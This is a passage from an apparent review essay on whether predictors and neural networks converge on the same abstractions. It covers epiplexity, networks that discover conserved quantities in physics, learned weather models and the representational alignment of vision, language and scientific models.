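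Nayebi also proves that two agents' memories must match, apart from labels, if both do almost perfectly on the same family of tests and neither keeps distinctions that the tests don't require. An agent can do well on the tests and still keep unneeded distinctions, so the theorem has to assume minimal memory as well as shared goals. These assumptions correspond to two of the four conditions in *Abstractions are not Natural*.

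The role of the senses also depends on the agent's goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* shows that the transition probabilities can be recovered even from an agent that cannot tell any states apart, as long as its goals concern the real states. Such an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. An agent whose goals concern only what it observes can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

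The agent's body matters in a similar way. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, studied agents such as robot arms, whose actions include picking up a block. They proved that a competent agent needs to model only the actions that reliably work for it in a given state. Such a partial model can save a lot of computing. For a ten-step task with 20 possible actions at each step, a blind search needs about $20^{10}$ tries. Considering only five useful actions at each step reduces this to $5^{10}$, about a million times fewer. But the search will fail if the model leaves out an action that the task requires.

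In a simulated task with three blocks, a language model that had to consider every action found no successful plan within four rounds of search. When it considered only the actions it judged possible, it found one after an average of 2.75 rounds, though in only four runs. Which actions are useful depends on what a gripper can do, so the need to save computing could lead predictors with different bodies to model different parts of the same world.

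### Concepts that only a limited predictor needs

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure how much structure a predictor with limited computing can learn from data. They consider every program $P$ that can calculate the probability of any possible data $X$ within a time limit $T$. The best of these programs minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

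The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of further bits needed to record the data using the program. For the best program, the first term is the data's *epiplexity* and the second is its *time-bounded entropy*.

Random digits have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program predicts them as well as any program can. The sequence 010101… has little entropy or epiplexity. Epiplexity is high only if a long program shortens the encoding of the data by more bits than the program itself adds. It also depends on the time limit. The output of a good random-number generator looks random to any predictor that doesn't have time to work out the generator's starting value, even though a short program produced it.

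Finzi and colleagues tested this on rows of 64 cells, each containing 0 or 1. A fixed rule updated each row 48 times, and a network had to predict the final row from the first. Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so after 48 steps the original pattern has only shifted sideways. The network learned this quickly. Under rule 30 it made no progress, and the final row was effectively random to it. Under rule 54, in which a cell flips if at least one of its neighbours contains a 1, the network kept improving slowly and the epiplexity was high.

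Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide. A predictor with enough computing can apply the rule step by step, which takes only a short program. A more limited predictor does better if it recognises the patterns and learns what happens when they collide. Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that could work through the rows in between. With little computing, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose as they got more computing, probably because they learned more patterns and collisions. Above a certain amount of computing, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the epiplexity dropped sharply.

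This supports Wentworth's argument from limited computing, but it also shows that a concept can stop being useful once a predictor has enough computing. A more capable predictor of rule 54 doesn't need the travelling patterns. Finzi and colleagues think this is unusual. With natural data and realistic amounts of computing, they expect more computing to reveal more structure. Simulating the helium step by step would take about three million years for each simulated second, which is far beyond any realistic amount of computing.

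A predictor may also need concepts that played no part in producing the data. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever gave the example of a murder mystery. The author can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to work it out from them. In one experiment, networks received an incomplete table of probabilities for moving between eight symbols, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols generated from the complete table. Generating the sequence only requires looking up probabilities. The networks learned to look up the visible probabilities and also to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. Their epiplexity was higher than when all or none of the table was visible. A predictor with unlimited computing could work backwards from the data by brute force, so it would have less need for such methods.

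The order of the data can affect what a network learns. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on the same chess games, written with either the moves or the final position first. Working out the moves from the position is harder, and the epiplexity was higher when the position came first. After further training, the networks given the position first were as good as the others at chess puzzles and much better at judging which side was ahead.

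Epiplexity measures how much structure there is, in bits, but doesn't identify the concepts. Two programs of the same length could group the same data in different ways. These experiments are therefore good evidence that limited predictors need coarse concepts, but they don't show that different predictors need the same ones.

### Agreement between similar learners

The post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* accepts that learners often share concepts, and compares this to the similar shapes of sharks and dolphins. It attributes the similarity to similar pressures and similar data, and doesn't assume that the concepts come mainly from the structure of the world. The most widespread pressure is to save computing and memory. Describing an apple atom by atom takes about $10^{25}$ numbers, but treating it as a single object takes only a few, such as its position and momentum.

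The post predicts that aliens will share our concepts of arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects, because computation uses resources in every physical system. If they also live at scales similar to ours, roughly a metre, a second and a kilogram, it predicts that they will have concepts such as containers, tools and obstacles. It predicts that they will share our concepts of chairs, money and promises only if they study Earth or learn from human data.

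Agreement of this kind can depend on details of the learners, as the shark's shape depends on having a backbone. According to the post, it is therefore likely to be fragile. Two systems might agree about ordinary cases but disagree after a change in design or training, or when someone optimises hard for one system's version of a concept. The post's main example is images designed to fool classifiers. The main practical question it raises is whether AI systems' moral concepts would diverge from ours in the same way.

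Several commenters thought the distinction from natural abstractions was unclear. One argued that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use little time and memory, are nearly universal. If these are enough to make learners agree, the two hypotheses are hard to tell apart. The commenter said the claim becomes weaker and less interesting if learners need more in common. The results on competent agents suggest that they need more, because what an agent must predict depends on its goals. Like Wentworth, the commenter also expected agents with different senses to share many abstractions. Another commenter noted that psychologists already have a similar theory, *resource rationality*, which explains human thinking as an efficient use of limited mental resources.

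Another objection was that similarity depends on how we describe things. Colours that are close together in their amounts of red, green and blue can be far apart in hue, saturation and lightness. If concepts are groups of similar things, natural abstractions require a naturally correct way to measure similarity. The convergent abstraction hypothesis requires only that learners happen to measure it in similar ways.

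A defender of natural abstractions replied that concepts don't have to be visible groups. Suppose that dots on a page come from two sources, and a smooth, reversible transformation then warps the page until no groups are visible. The shortest description of the dots still includes two sources, and a predictor can make a good guess about which source each dot came from, but only if it can find that description. A transformation that is reversible in principle but takes too much computation to reverse in practice, such as encryption, would hide the two sources from any predictor with limited computing.

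## Whether trained networks find conserved quantities

Researchers can use physics to test directly whether limited predictors find the right coarse concepts. They can train a network on motions whose conserved quantities they already know, then look for those quantities inside it.

### Squeezing the data through a few numbers

Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, built SciNet, a network in which an encoder compresses observations into a few numbers and a decoder answers a question using only those numbers. In one simulated test, a free ball hits a ball that is rotating about a fixed point on a one-metre rod. The encoder receives five noisy positions of each ball before the collision. The question consists of five positions of the free ball after the collision and a time, and the decoder must predict where the rotating ball will be at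 that time.

The encoder could pass on only one number. If both balls have a mass of 1 kilogram, the total angular momentum is

$$J = \omega - v_x,$$

where $\omega$ is the rod's angular velocity and $v_x$ is the free ball's sideways velocity. The collision changes both but leaves $J$ the same, so the new angular velocity is $\omega' = J + v_x'$. The decoder can work out $v_x'$ from the question, which means $J$ is all it needs from the encoder. After training, the single number did track $J$, and the predicted positions were off by less than 4% of the rod's length.

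Angular momentum was the right summary because of the question being asked. If the question had been about the rotating ball's position before the collision, the encoder would have had to output $\omega$ instead. In another test, SciNet saw 50 positions of a damped pendulum and had to predict later ones. It had three numbers available but used only two, which tracked the spring constant and the damping. Both stay fixed during each swing and determine its future, though neither is a conserved quantity of the motion in the way energy is.

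SciNet also received simulated angles of Mars and the Sun as viewed from Earth. This time its internal numbers could change only by a constant amount per step. It stored combinations of the two planets' angles as viewed from the Sun, which resembles Copernicus's discovery. But the simulation used circular orbits, in which only the angles around the Sun grow steadily, so the restriction strongly favoured those angles. SciNet couldn't separate Earth's angle from Mars's, because any fixed combination of the two also grows steadily. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) repeated the test with a network that learned the rates of change itself. This network also found combinations of the two angles, and learned that they change at constant rates.

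### Counting without naming

A different approach is to count the conserved quantities before trying to identify them. Four numbers describe the state of a planet moving in a plane, two for position and two for velocity. If the orbit is a closed ellipse, the planet's state stays on a one-dimensional curve in the four-dimensional space of states. The three missing dimensions correspond to three conserved quantities: the energy, the angular momentum and the direction in which the ellipse points.

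Liu and Tegmark (2020), in *AI Poincaré*, automated this count. Their program adds random noise to a state and trains a network to pull the noisy state back to the states the system visits. The pulled-back points spread along the directions in which the system can move, and hardly at all in the others. Each direction with almost no spread counts as one conserved quantity. The program found the correct number for all five systems they tried, including three bodies under gravity. A second program then searched for formulas for the conserved quantities and found 10 of the 13.

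The number of conserved quantities can depend on how long someone observes the system. Suppose gravity weakened with distance as $1/r^{2+\epsilon}$ instead of $1/r^2$. An elliptical orbit would then turn by an angle of roughly $\epsilon$ per revolution, so for $\epsilon = 0.01$ its direction would be useful to remember for about 100 revolutions. AI Poincaré detected from the trajectories alone that this direction stops being conserved. It also detected that a close pair of stars, with a third star farther away, nearly conserves its own energy and angular momentum until the third star's pull changes them. This doesn't show that ordinary predictors find conserved quantities, since the program was designed to look for them. *AI Poincaré 2.0* (2022) also warns that earlier methods might miss some, and works from the equations of motion instead.

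Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, started from video with 49,152 numbers per frame. They trained a network to predict the next two frames from the last two, then estimated how many independent numbers its internal code contained. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a small distance $r$ of a given point grows as $r^d$, so counting neighbours gives an estimate of $d$. For a double pendulum, whose state consists of two angles and two angular velocities, the estimate was 4.7, according to Columbia Engineering (2022). The researchers rounded their estimates to the nearest even number, because positions and velocities come in pairs, and trained a second network to compress the code to that many numbers.

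Two of the four resulting variables roughly matched the angles of the arms. The team compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but found no good match. When they restarted the program, it found four variables again, but different ones. Columbia Engineering took this to show that there are alternative ways to describe the universe.

That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. If two sets of four variables both determine the pendulum's complete state, they only label the same states differently, although translating between them could be complicated. A small extra network could estimate a single pendulum's angle from the two discovered variables with an error of about 6 degrees, and could also estimate its energy.

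The compact variables were most useful for long forecasts. When Chen and colleagues forecast the double pendulum by feeding each prediction back in to get the next one, networks with 64 or 8,192 internal numbers soon produced blurred images or an empty background. Passing the prediction through the four variables kept the images recognisable for longer, although it made each step less accurate. The improvement came from restricting the forecast to possible states of the pendulum, and nothing in the method kept the pendulum's energy constant.

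### Energy or the Lagrangian

Physicists can derive the same motion from different functions. For a weight on a spring, with position $x$ and velocity $y$ in suitable units, the kinetic energy is $T = \tfrac12 y^2$ and the potential energy is $V = \tfrac12 x^2$. The *Hamiltonian* is the total energy, $H = T + V$, while the *Lagrangian* is the difference, $L = T - V$. The weight's acceleration is

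$$-\frac{\partial H}{\partial x} = -x \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\partial L/\partial x}{\partial^2 L/\partial y^2} = -x .$$

Both give the same forecast, but only $H$ is conserved. $L$ changes throughout each swing.

Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, built a network that could learn either a Hamiltonian or a Lagrangian. For each physical system, the network learns one function $S(x,y)$. A final layer, shared by all the systems, predicts the acceleration by combining 172 terms made from $S$, its derivatives and the inputs. To classify what a network had learned, they fitted $S$ with $c_1T + c_2V$, where $T$ is kinetic energy and $V$ is potential energy, and checked whether the two coefficients had the same sign, as in the Hamiltonian $T + V$, or opposite signs, as in the Lagrangian $T - V$.

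Over 90% of networks trained from different random starting points on only the spring or the pendulum learned something like the energy. As the training expanded to include gravity, a spring obeying Einstein's relativity and two invented systems, the networks shifted towards the Lagrangian, probably because the Hamiltonian equations need momentum, while the data contained velocities. Momentum is proportional to velocity for the simple spring, but not in relativity. On a double pendulum, the Lagrangian terms fitted a network's internal activity with an $R^2$ of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for the Hamiltonian terms.

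So more varied training made the networks converge on a function that isn't conserved. The energy can still be calculated from it, since $y\,\partial L/\partial y - L = T + V$, but the network doesn't have to do that calculation.

Fu and colleagues conclude that their AI scientists agree, because the main pattern of activity in the final layer was strongly correlated between networks. Some of this agreement was unavoidable, since the terms in that layer must add up to the same acceleration in every accurate network. The design also required each network to describe a system with a single function and its derivatives, which is much of what physicists mean by a Hamiltonian or a Lagrangian.

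### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues built far fewer assumptions into their model. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 20 billion tokens of planetary positions from 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

To find out whether the network had also learned Newtonian mechanics, the researchers tested what it could easily learn next. A network that already represents Newton's variables should need only a few examples to learn a new quantity that depends on them. The researchers made 100 small datasets of simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They trained the network a little further on each and compared its predictions for new cases with those of a model that received these variables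 directly. The network often made similar predictions for very different physical states, and different predictions for similar ones.

They also trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, then used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$. The search found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on the distance. The same procedure found the correct law for a model that received the true variables.

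The force test requires a planet's own mass, which was hardly needed for the original forecasts. A heavier planet feels a proportionally stronger pull, so its mass has almost no effect on its path. Training a network only on paths therefore does little to make it track that mass. However, this can't explain the missing distance.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar result with the board game Othello. The networks' moves were usually legal, but when one network was trained to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the real one. Training on the next move had favoured grouping together boards with the same legal next moves, even though predicting the rest of the game requires distinguishing between them.

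Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that much of the failure with orbits came from the training setup. The earlier transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate that token 3,000 is next to token 3,001, so it had to learn the layout of space from the data. A linear map from its token codes to the true coordinates had an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues instead gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to past positions during training so that the network learned to cope with its own small errors.

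The new networks still didn't learn Newton's law until the researchers limited the input to recent positions. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's last two positions are enough to find the next one if the time between them is short. The table shows how well linear maps could recover two kinds of quantity from the networks' internal activity.

| Past positions available | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the shape and direction of the ellipse |
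|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the network with two positions Newtonian and the other Keplerian, after Johannes Kepler, who discovered that planets move in ellipses. A planet's energy per unit mass is $-GM/2a$, where $GM$ measures the strength of the Sun's gravity and $a$ is half the length of the ellipse. Its angular momentum per unit mass is $b\sqrt{GM/a}$, where $b$ is half the width. The Keplerian network had therefore encoded conserved quantities almost perfectly, while the Newtonian one had mainly encoded a force that changes from moment to moment. Liu and colleagues nevertheless regard the Keplerian network as a curve-fitter that lacks real physical understanding.

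The Keplerian network also made better long forecasts. Fitting an ellipse to many noisy positions averages out their errors, while a calculation from two positions carries their errors into the forecast. In a solar system where planets disturb each other's orbits, fitted ellipses would eventually fail, but the force law would still work. Which concept is more useful depends on how much of the past a predictor can see and how regular the motion is.

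Liu and colleagues checked only whether linear maps could recover the force. They didn't test whether the networks could learn new Newtonian quantities from a few examples, so their reply doesn't show that the new networks would pass the original test. They also used ideal orbits that all had the same central mass, so the force per unit mass depended only on the planet's position.

A quantity that never varies in training is particularly hard to learn as a variable. *NewtPhys* (2026) tested ten large vision models by attaching small decoders that estimate the forces at each point in a video. The decoders were trained on scenes with Earth's gravity. When the strength of gravity changed, they still got its direction about right but made severe errors in its strength.

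### Present but unused

The linear maps in these studies test whether a simple rule can recover a concept. *The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) also tests whether the network uses the concept. The researchers trained a small network to predict a pendulum's next state from its present angle and velocity. A linear map could recover the energy from the network's internal activity with an $R^2$ of 1.00. The researchers then replaced the value along the direction in that activity that tracked the energy with the value from a different swing, and let the network finish its calculation.

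If the network had been using this number, its forecast should have changed to suit the new energy. The correlation between the change in energy and the change in the output was −0.01. They next trained a new output layer to predict how far the pendulum would swing, using the same internal activity. The turning point depends only on the energy, and now the correlation was 0.97. Other systems gave similar results:

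| System | Quantity | $R^2$ of the linear map | Correlation, next state | Correlation, new output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Body circling a centre | angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Body under $1/r^2$ gravity | energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Fluid flow (158 million parameters) | kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

The last row is a large pretrained model of fluids, called Poseidon-B, which the researchers didn't train themselves.

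The pendulum result is what we should expect from the physics. Its present angle and velocity already determine the next state, so the energy adds nothing. The high correlation with the new output is less informative than it looks, because any layer that successfully predicts the turning point has to respond to the energy somehow. It shows what a new reader of the network's activity would do, while the rest of the network stays the same. The test also changes only one direction at a time, so it could miss energy that the network stores in several places. (The paper gives one correlation as −1.02, which is impossible, so its exact figures need some caution.)

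A network can encode a quantity without using it, and this can matter when conditions change. Liao and Cao trained twelve networks on a task with a misleading shortcut. The relevant quantity could be recovered from all twelve with an $R^2$ of 1.00. But once the shortcut stopped working, the six networks that relied on it had an accuracy of 0.14, while the six that used the quantity had an accuracy of 1.00.

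### How badly networks break conservation

In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) tested whether accurate forecasts keep energy constant. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to predict small steps in the motion of a projectile, a pendulum and a weight on a spring, then chained 200 steps together. The positions were accurate, but the energy varied 7,500 to 36,000 times as much as in the training data, even though the researchers nudged every step back towards a constant value of a learned energy.

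Those ratios are so large mainly because the energy in the training data was constant to within about a millionth of a unit. For the pendulum, the energy in the forecasts typically varied by 0.023 units, which is less than 0.2% of the range of about 14 units covered by different swings in the data. The 200 steps also lasted only one second, about half of a full swing, and a small error in the energy has little effect on the position over such a short time. As with the simple integrators described earlier, the error would matter much more if it kept growing.

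The same study tried to discover energy by having a network find any function of the state that stays constant during a motion but differs between motions. For the pendulum and the spring, the function it found had almost no correlation with the energy. Any function of the energy also stays constant, including one that rises and then falls as the energy increases, so constancy alone isn't enough to identify the energy itself. When the researchers also rewarded a match with the true energy at the start of each motion, the $R^2$ rose above 0.99.

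In *Hamilton-Jacobi Networks*, Saltzis and Tefas (2026) describe a network whose encoder turns a state and a time into a set of numbers, and whose decoder turns those numbers and any other time back into a state. They prove that the forecasts are perfect on the training data if and only if the encoder gives the same numbers for every state in a stretch of motion. In that sense, perfect prediction with this network requires conserved quantities. The proof covers both chaotic and regular systems.

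These conserved quantities are very different from the energy of a gas, though. The encoder has to, in effect, run the motion backwards to time zero and record the starting state in some system of coordinates. That state never changes, so it counts as conserved, but it has as many numbers as the present state and contains all the same information. For the litre of helium, it would be the entire starting microstate. The energy can be calculated from it. In tests on a spring, a pendulum and a chaotic system called Hénon-Heiles, simple polynomials of the encoder's numbers matched the energy with an $R^2$ of at least 0.944.

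### Learned weather models

Machine-learned weather models are a large-scale test of prediction without built-in conservation laws. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, and Pangu-Weather, from Huawei, learned from decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its present state. Neither contains a rule that conserves mass or energy. *Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) reports that GraphCast was more accurate than the leading conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures, in forecasts of up to ten days.

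Imposing conservation laws still improved the forecasts of FuXi, a learned weather model. Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI Weather Prediction Models Using Global Mass and Energy Conservation Schemes*, added corrections to make the model conserve dry air and total atmospheric energy and balance its moisture budget. The improvement was larger for later days. Rainfall forecasts improved the most, because the original model produced too much drizzle.

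A learned model can also forecast well while misrepresenting how small errors grow in the atmosphere. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, made tiny changes to Pangu-Weather's starting state. In conventional models, such changes grow very fast at first, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. They did not in Pangu-Weather, so someone relying on it would wrongly conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. When the changes were as large as the errors in today's measurements, they grew much more like they do in a conventional model.

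This makes it harder to interpret a result in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025). Meteorologists have long put the limit for useful forecasts of particular weather at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim adjusted GraphCast's starting states until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days. Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments required knowing the later weather. When Pangu-Weather started from the same adjusted states, its error fell by at most 21%. The adjustments therefore partly corrected real errors in the measurements and partly compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

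If the atmosphere does stay predictable for a month, detailed knowledge of its starting state remains useful longer than meteorologists thought, and forecasters can put off relying on coarse quantities alone.

### How the need depends on the forecast length

A network doesn't need conserved quantities to predict the next step of a fully observed system. They can often be recovered from its activity, as the pendulum's energy was, but the forecast doesn't depend on them. They help with longer forecasts because they summarise a long noisy record, as the ellipse does, and keep small errors from adding up, as in the weather model.

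None of these experiments reaches the point where a predictor should need the energy. In the gas, that point comes when chaos has made every other detail useless for forecasting a single particle. The orbits and pendulums are small systems whose details stay useful for the whole forecast, and Poseidon-B was tested only one step ahead. The closest case to the gas is the pendulum's turning point, which depends on the energy alone. A closer test would train networks on imprecise snapshots of many colliding particles to predict one particle's velocity after longer and longer delays. This could show whether ordinary training reaches the best long-run forecast, and whether the networks come to use the energy explicitly in the process.

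## Whether AI models come to represent the world alike

Physicists know in advance which quantities a network could use to predict a pendulum. Nobody knows the equivalent quantities for photographs or English prose, so researchers compare networks with each other instead. They give two networks the same inputs and measure *representational alignment*, or how similarly the networks arrange those inputs internally.

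### Measuring agreement

A network turns each input into a list of numbers. Two networks' lists may differ in length, and the same position can stand for different things in each, so we compare which inputs each network places close together rather than comparing the lists number by number. A common measure finds each input's $k$ nearest neighbours in each network, then averages over all inputs the share of neighbours that the two networks have in common.

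Suppose there are six photographs and $k = 2$. Network A groups them by what they show, and network B groups them by background.

| Photograph | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on grass | dog, wolf | dog, car | 1/2 |
| Dog on grass | cat, wolf | cat, car | 1/2 |
| Wolf in snow | cat, dog | van, bus | 0 |
| Car on grass | van, bus | cat, dog | 0 |
| Van in snow | car, bus | wolf, bus | 1/2 |
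| Bus in snow | car, van | wolf, van | 1/2 |

The average is one third, which is below the chance level. Two unrelated arrangements would average two fifths, because each photograph's two nearest neighbours come from only five others. For $k$ neighbours among $n$ inputs, the chance level is $k/(n-1)$, so for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs it is just under 0.01.

This measure ignores everything except who is near whom. *Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, uses every pair of inputs. Let $K_{ij}$ be the similarity between inputs $i$ and $j$ in one network and $L_{ij}$ their similarity in the other, both adjusted so that they average zero. Then

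$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2\,\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}} .$$

It equals 1 when the two tables of similarities are proportional. It also falls when the tables disagree about how similar two largely unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

Landau and Keren argue that measures of this type can't solve the disjunction problem, so neither measure identifies the concepts behind an arrangement. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the score depends on the test inputs as well as the networks.

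### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues at MIT compared how 78 vision models represented 1,000 photographs of places. They also counted how many of 19 image-classification tasks each model could do at least 80% as well as the best model. The models that could do more tasks were more alike in which photographs they represented as similar. Most of the 78 models had the same basic design. Many had learned from synthetic images, and this unusual data may explain some of the variety among the weaker models.

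Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. For each picture and its caption, they compared the ten nearest neighbours, meaning the items each model represented most similarly. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models. But the score reached only about 0.16, which means that fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched on average. The researchers left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or real disagreement.

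"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three causes for the trend toward similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on many tasks leaves less room for models to differ. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, which may stop large networks from using their extra capacity in different ways.

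They also worked out an idealised case. Some networks learn by guessing whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough data and capacity, such a network arranges observations so that

$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant},$$

where $f(a)$ is the network's list of numbers for observation $a$ and $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur together. Two things that occur together four times as often as chance would predict get a similarity of $\log 4$, plus the constant. If every event had exactly one picture and one caption, the probabilities would be the same for pictures as for captions, and so would the similarities.

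Real pictures and captions don't match one to one. A caption leaves out most of what a picture shows, and a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to show in a picture. Huh and colleagues accept that networks can't converge fully if they receive different information. In their test, longer and more detailed captions increased alignment.

### What the corrections leave

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić of EPFL found two ways in which larger networks get higher scores by chance. First, the chance level of CKA grows roughly as $d/n$, where $d$ is the length of a network's lists and $n$ is the number of inputs. This ratio was as high as 8 in the comparison of pictures and captions. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper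 networks have more pairs of layers that could match well by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues randomly shuffled which caption went with which picture, repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers, and did this many times. Let $\tau$ be the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. The corrected score is

$$\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}$$

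for a raw score $s$ above $\tau$, and zero otherwise. If $\tau$ were 0.20, for example, a raw score of 0.30 would become 0.125.

After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its alignment with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when alignment was measured with CKA, but stayed near 0.85 when it was measured by shared neighbours. In a further test, the networks matched in which inputs were neighbours but not in how far apart those inputs were. Gröger and colleagues therefore replaced the Platonic hypothesis with a weaker "Aristotelian" one, in which networks converge only on neighbourhoods.

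In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that even these neighbourhoods are coarse. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be some other vehicle because nothing closer is available. Among millions, vision and language models can both find good matches but choose different pictures. A vision model can find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car.

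| Pictures to choose from | Share in common, ten nearest | Share in common, single nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

With 15 million pictures, a vision model and a language model shared about one neighbour for every twelve pictures tested, counting the ten nearest neighbours of each picture. That is far above chance but still very little agreement. Two vision models, or two language models, stayed strongly aligned in the same test. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of pictures instead of the nearest ten, the alignment between vision and language barely changed as the collection grew. Ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures is also about 1%, so the local agreement that remained after Gröger and colleagues' correction is agreement about broad categories.

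The trend with capability also weakened when Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test on 55 language models, including recent ones. Among the newest models, better performance on tests of reasoning and general knowledge no longer came with closer alignment to vision models. The trend partly continued for two tests closer to ordinary text prediction. They used the same vision models throughout, which may have limited the alignment scores.

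Better captions closed only part of the gap. The gains stopped once captions reached 100 to 250 words, though captions of up to 500 words were tested. At that point, agreement between vision and language models was 83–92% of the agreement between vision models as measured by CKA, but only 51–58% by a measure that ranks all the distances between pictures. Koepke and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to fine detail. However, on the same ranking measure, agreement within single categories, such as one breed of dog, was 77–85% of that between vision models, so fine detail may not be the whole explanation.

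So even after both corrections, the models really do agree about what kinds of things there are. Natural latents suggest a reason. If a picture and its caption are treated as two parts of the world, the redundant information is what can be learned from either one alone. Both usually show that there is a car, but the car's pose may be clear only from the picture, and its model only from the caption. Predictors with different senses could then share the category "car" while arranging individual cars differently. Nobody has tested this explanation on these networks.

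### Galaxies and molecules

Astronomy allows a test that ordinary photographs don't, because different telescopes observe the same galaxies and astronomers have separate estimates of the galaxies' physical properties. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) used both to test eleven families of models, most of which had few galaxies in their training data. They fitted linear maps to estimate each galaxy's mass, its rate of star formation relative to its mass, and its *redshift*, the stretching of its light, which indicates its distance.

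Models that encoded these properties better had more neighbours in common when they received images of the same galaxies from two telescopes. This held even between images and spectra, which record how bright a galaxy is at each wavelength. The raw data of an image and a spectrum share almost nothing, so the agreement probably reflects the galaxies themselves. Removing the directions that encoded the physical properties reduced the alignment, while removing random directions did not. CKA mostly showed no such trend, which fits the Aristotelian hypothesis.

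Model size predicted alignment less reliably. Alignment increased with size in 60 of 96 comparisons, but in only 9 of 27 within the DINOv3 family. The smaller DINOv3 models are trained to imitate one very large model, and as they get bigger they become more like it and less like other developers' models.

Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*. They fitted a linear rule to estimate redshift from a network's activity on one survey's images, then applied it to the network's activity on another survey's images of the same galaxies. All 31 pairs of representations had significantly similar neighbourhoods. The rule's $R^2$ averaged 0.50 within a survey, but between surveys it was negative every time, with a median of −1.43, which is worse than guessing the average redshift for every galaxy.

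Redshift was recoverable from both sets of activity, but by different rules. Similarly, two maps can put the same towns next to each other even if one has north at the top and the other has east. The rule that colder towns are further up the page may work on the first map but will give bad forecasts on the second. Duraphe and colleagues did not allow any adjustment between surveys, so their result doesn't rule out a simple conversion. It does show that similar neighbourhoods alone don't let one predictor's rules work on another's representation.

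*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some of the models read molecules as strings of letters, and others received the positions of the atoms in space. Several pairs with one model of each kind had more similar representations than any pair of vision and language models in the original Platonic study. For materials, models that predicted a structure's energy more accurately also had representations more similar to those of the best model.

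However, molecular strings and atomic positions are easier to reconcile than pictures and captions. The small molecules tested were close to their lowest-energy shapes, so a string that gives the bonds contains most of the relevant information about the atoms' positions.

Models can also represent inputs alike because none of them has learned much about those inputs. Edamadaka and colleagues tested models trained mainly on materials on molecules very different from their training data. Nearly all the models produced similar representations that held little information. By measures that compare the whole arrangement of representations, the models were more alike on these molecules than on familiar materials, even though their predictions were worse.

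### A case of perfect agreement

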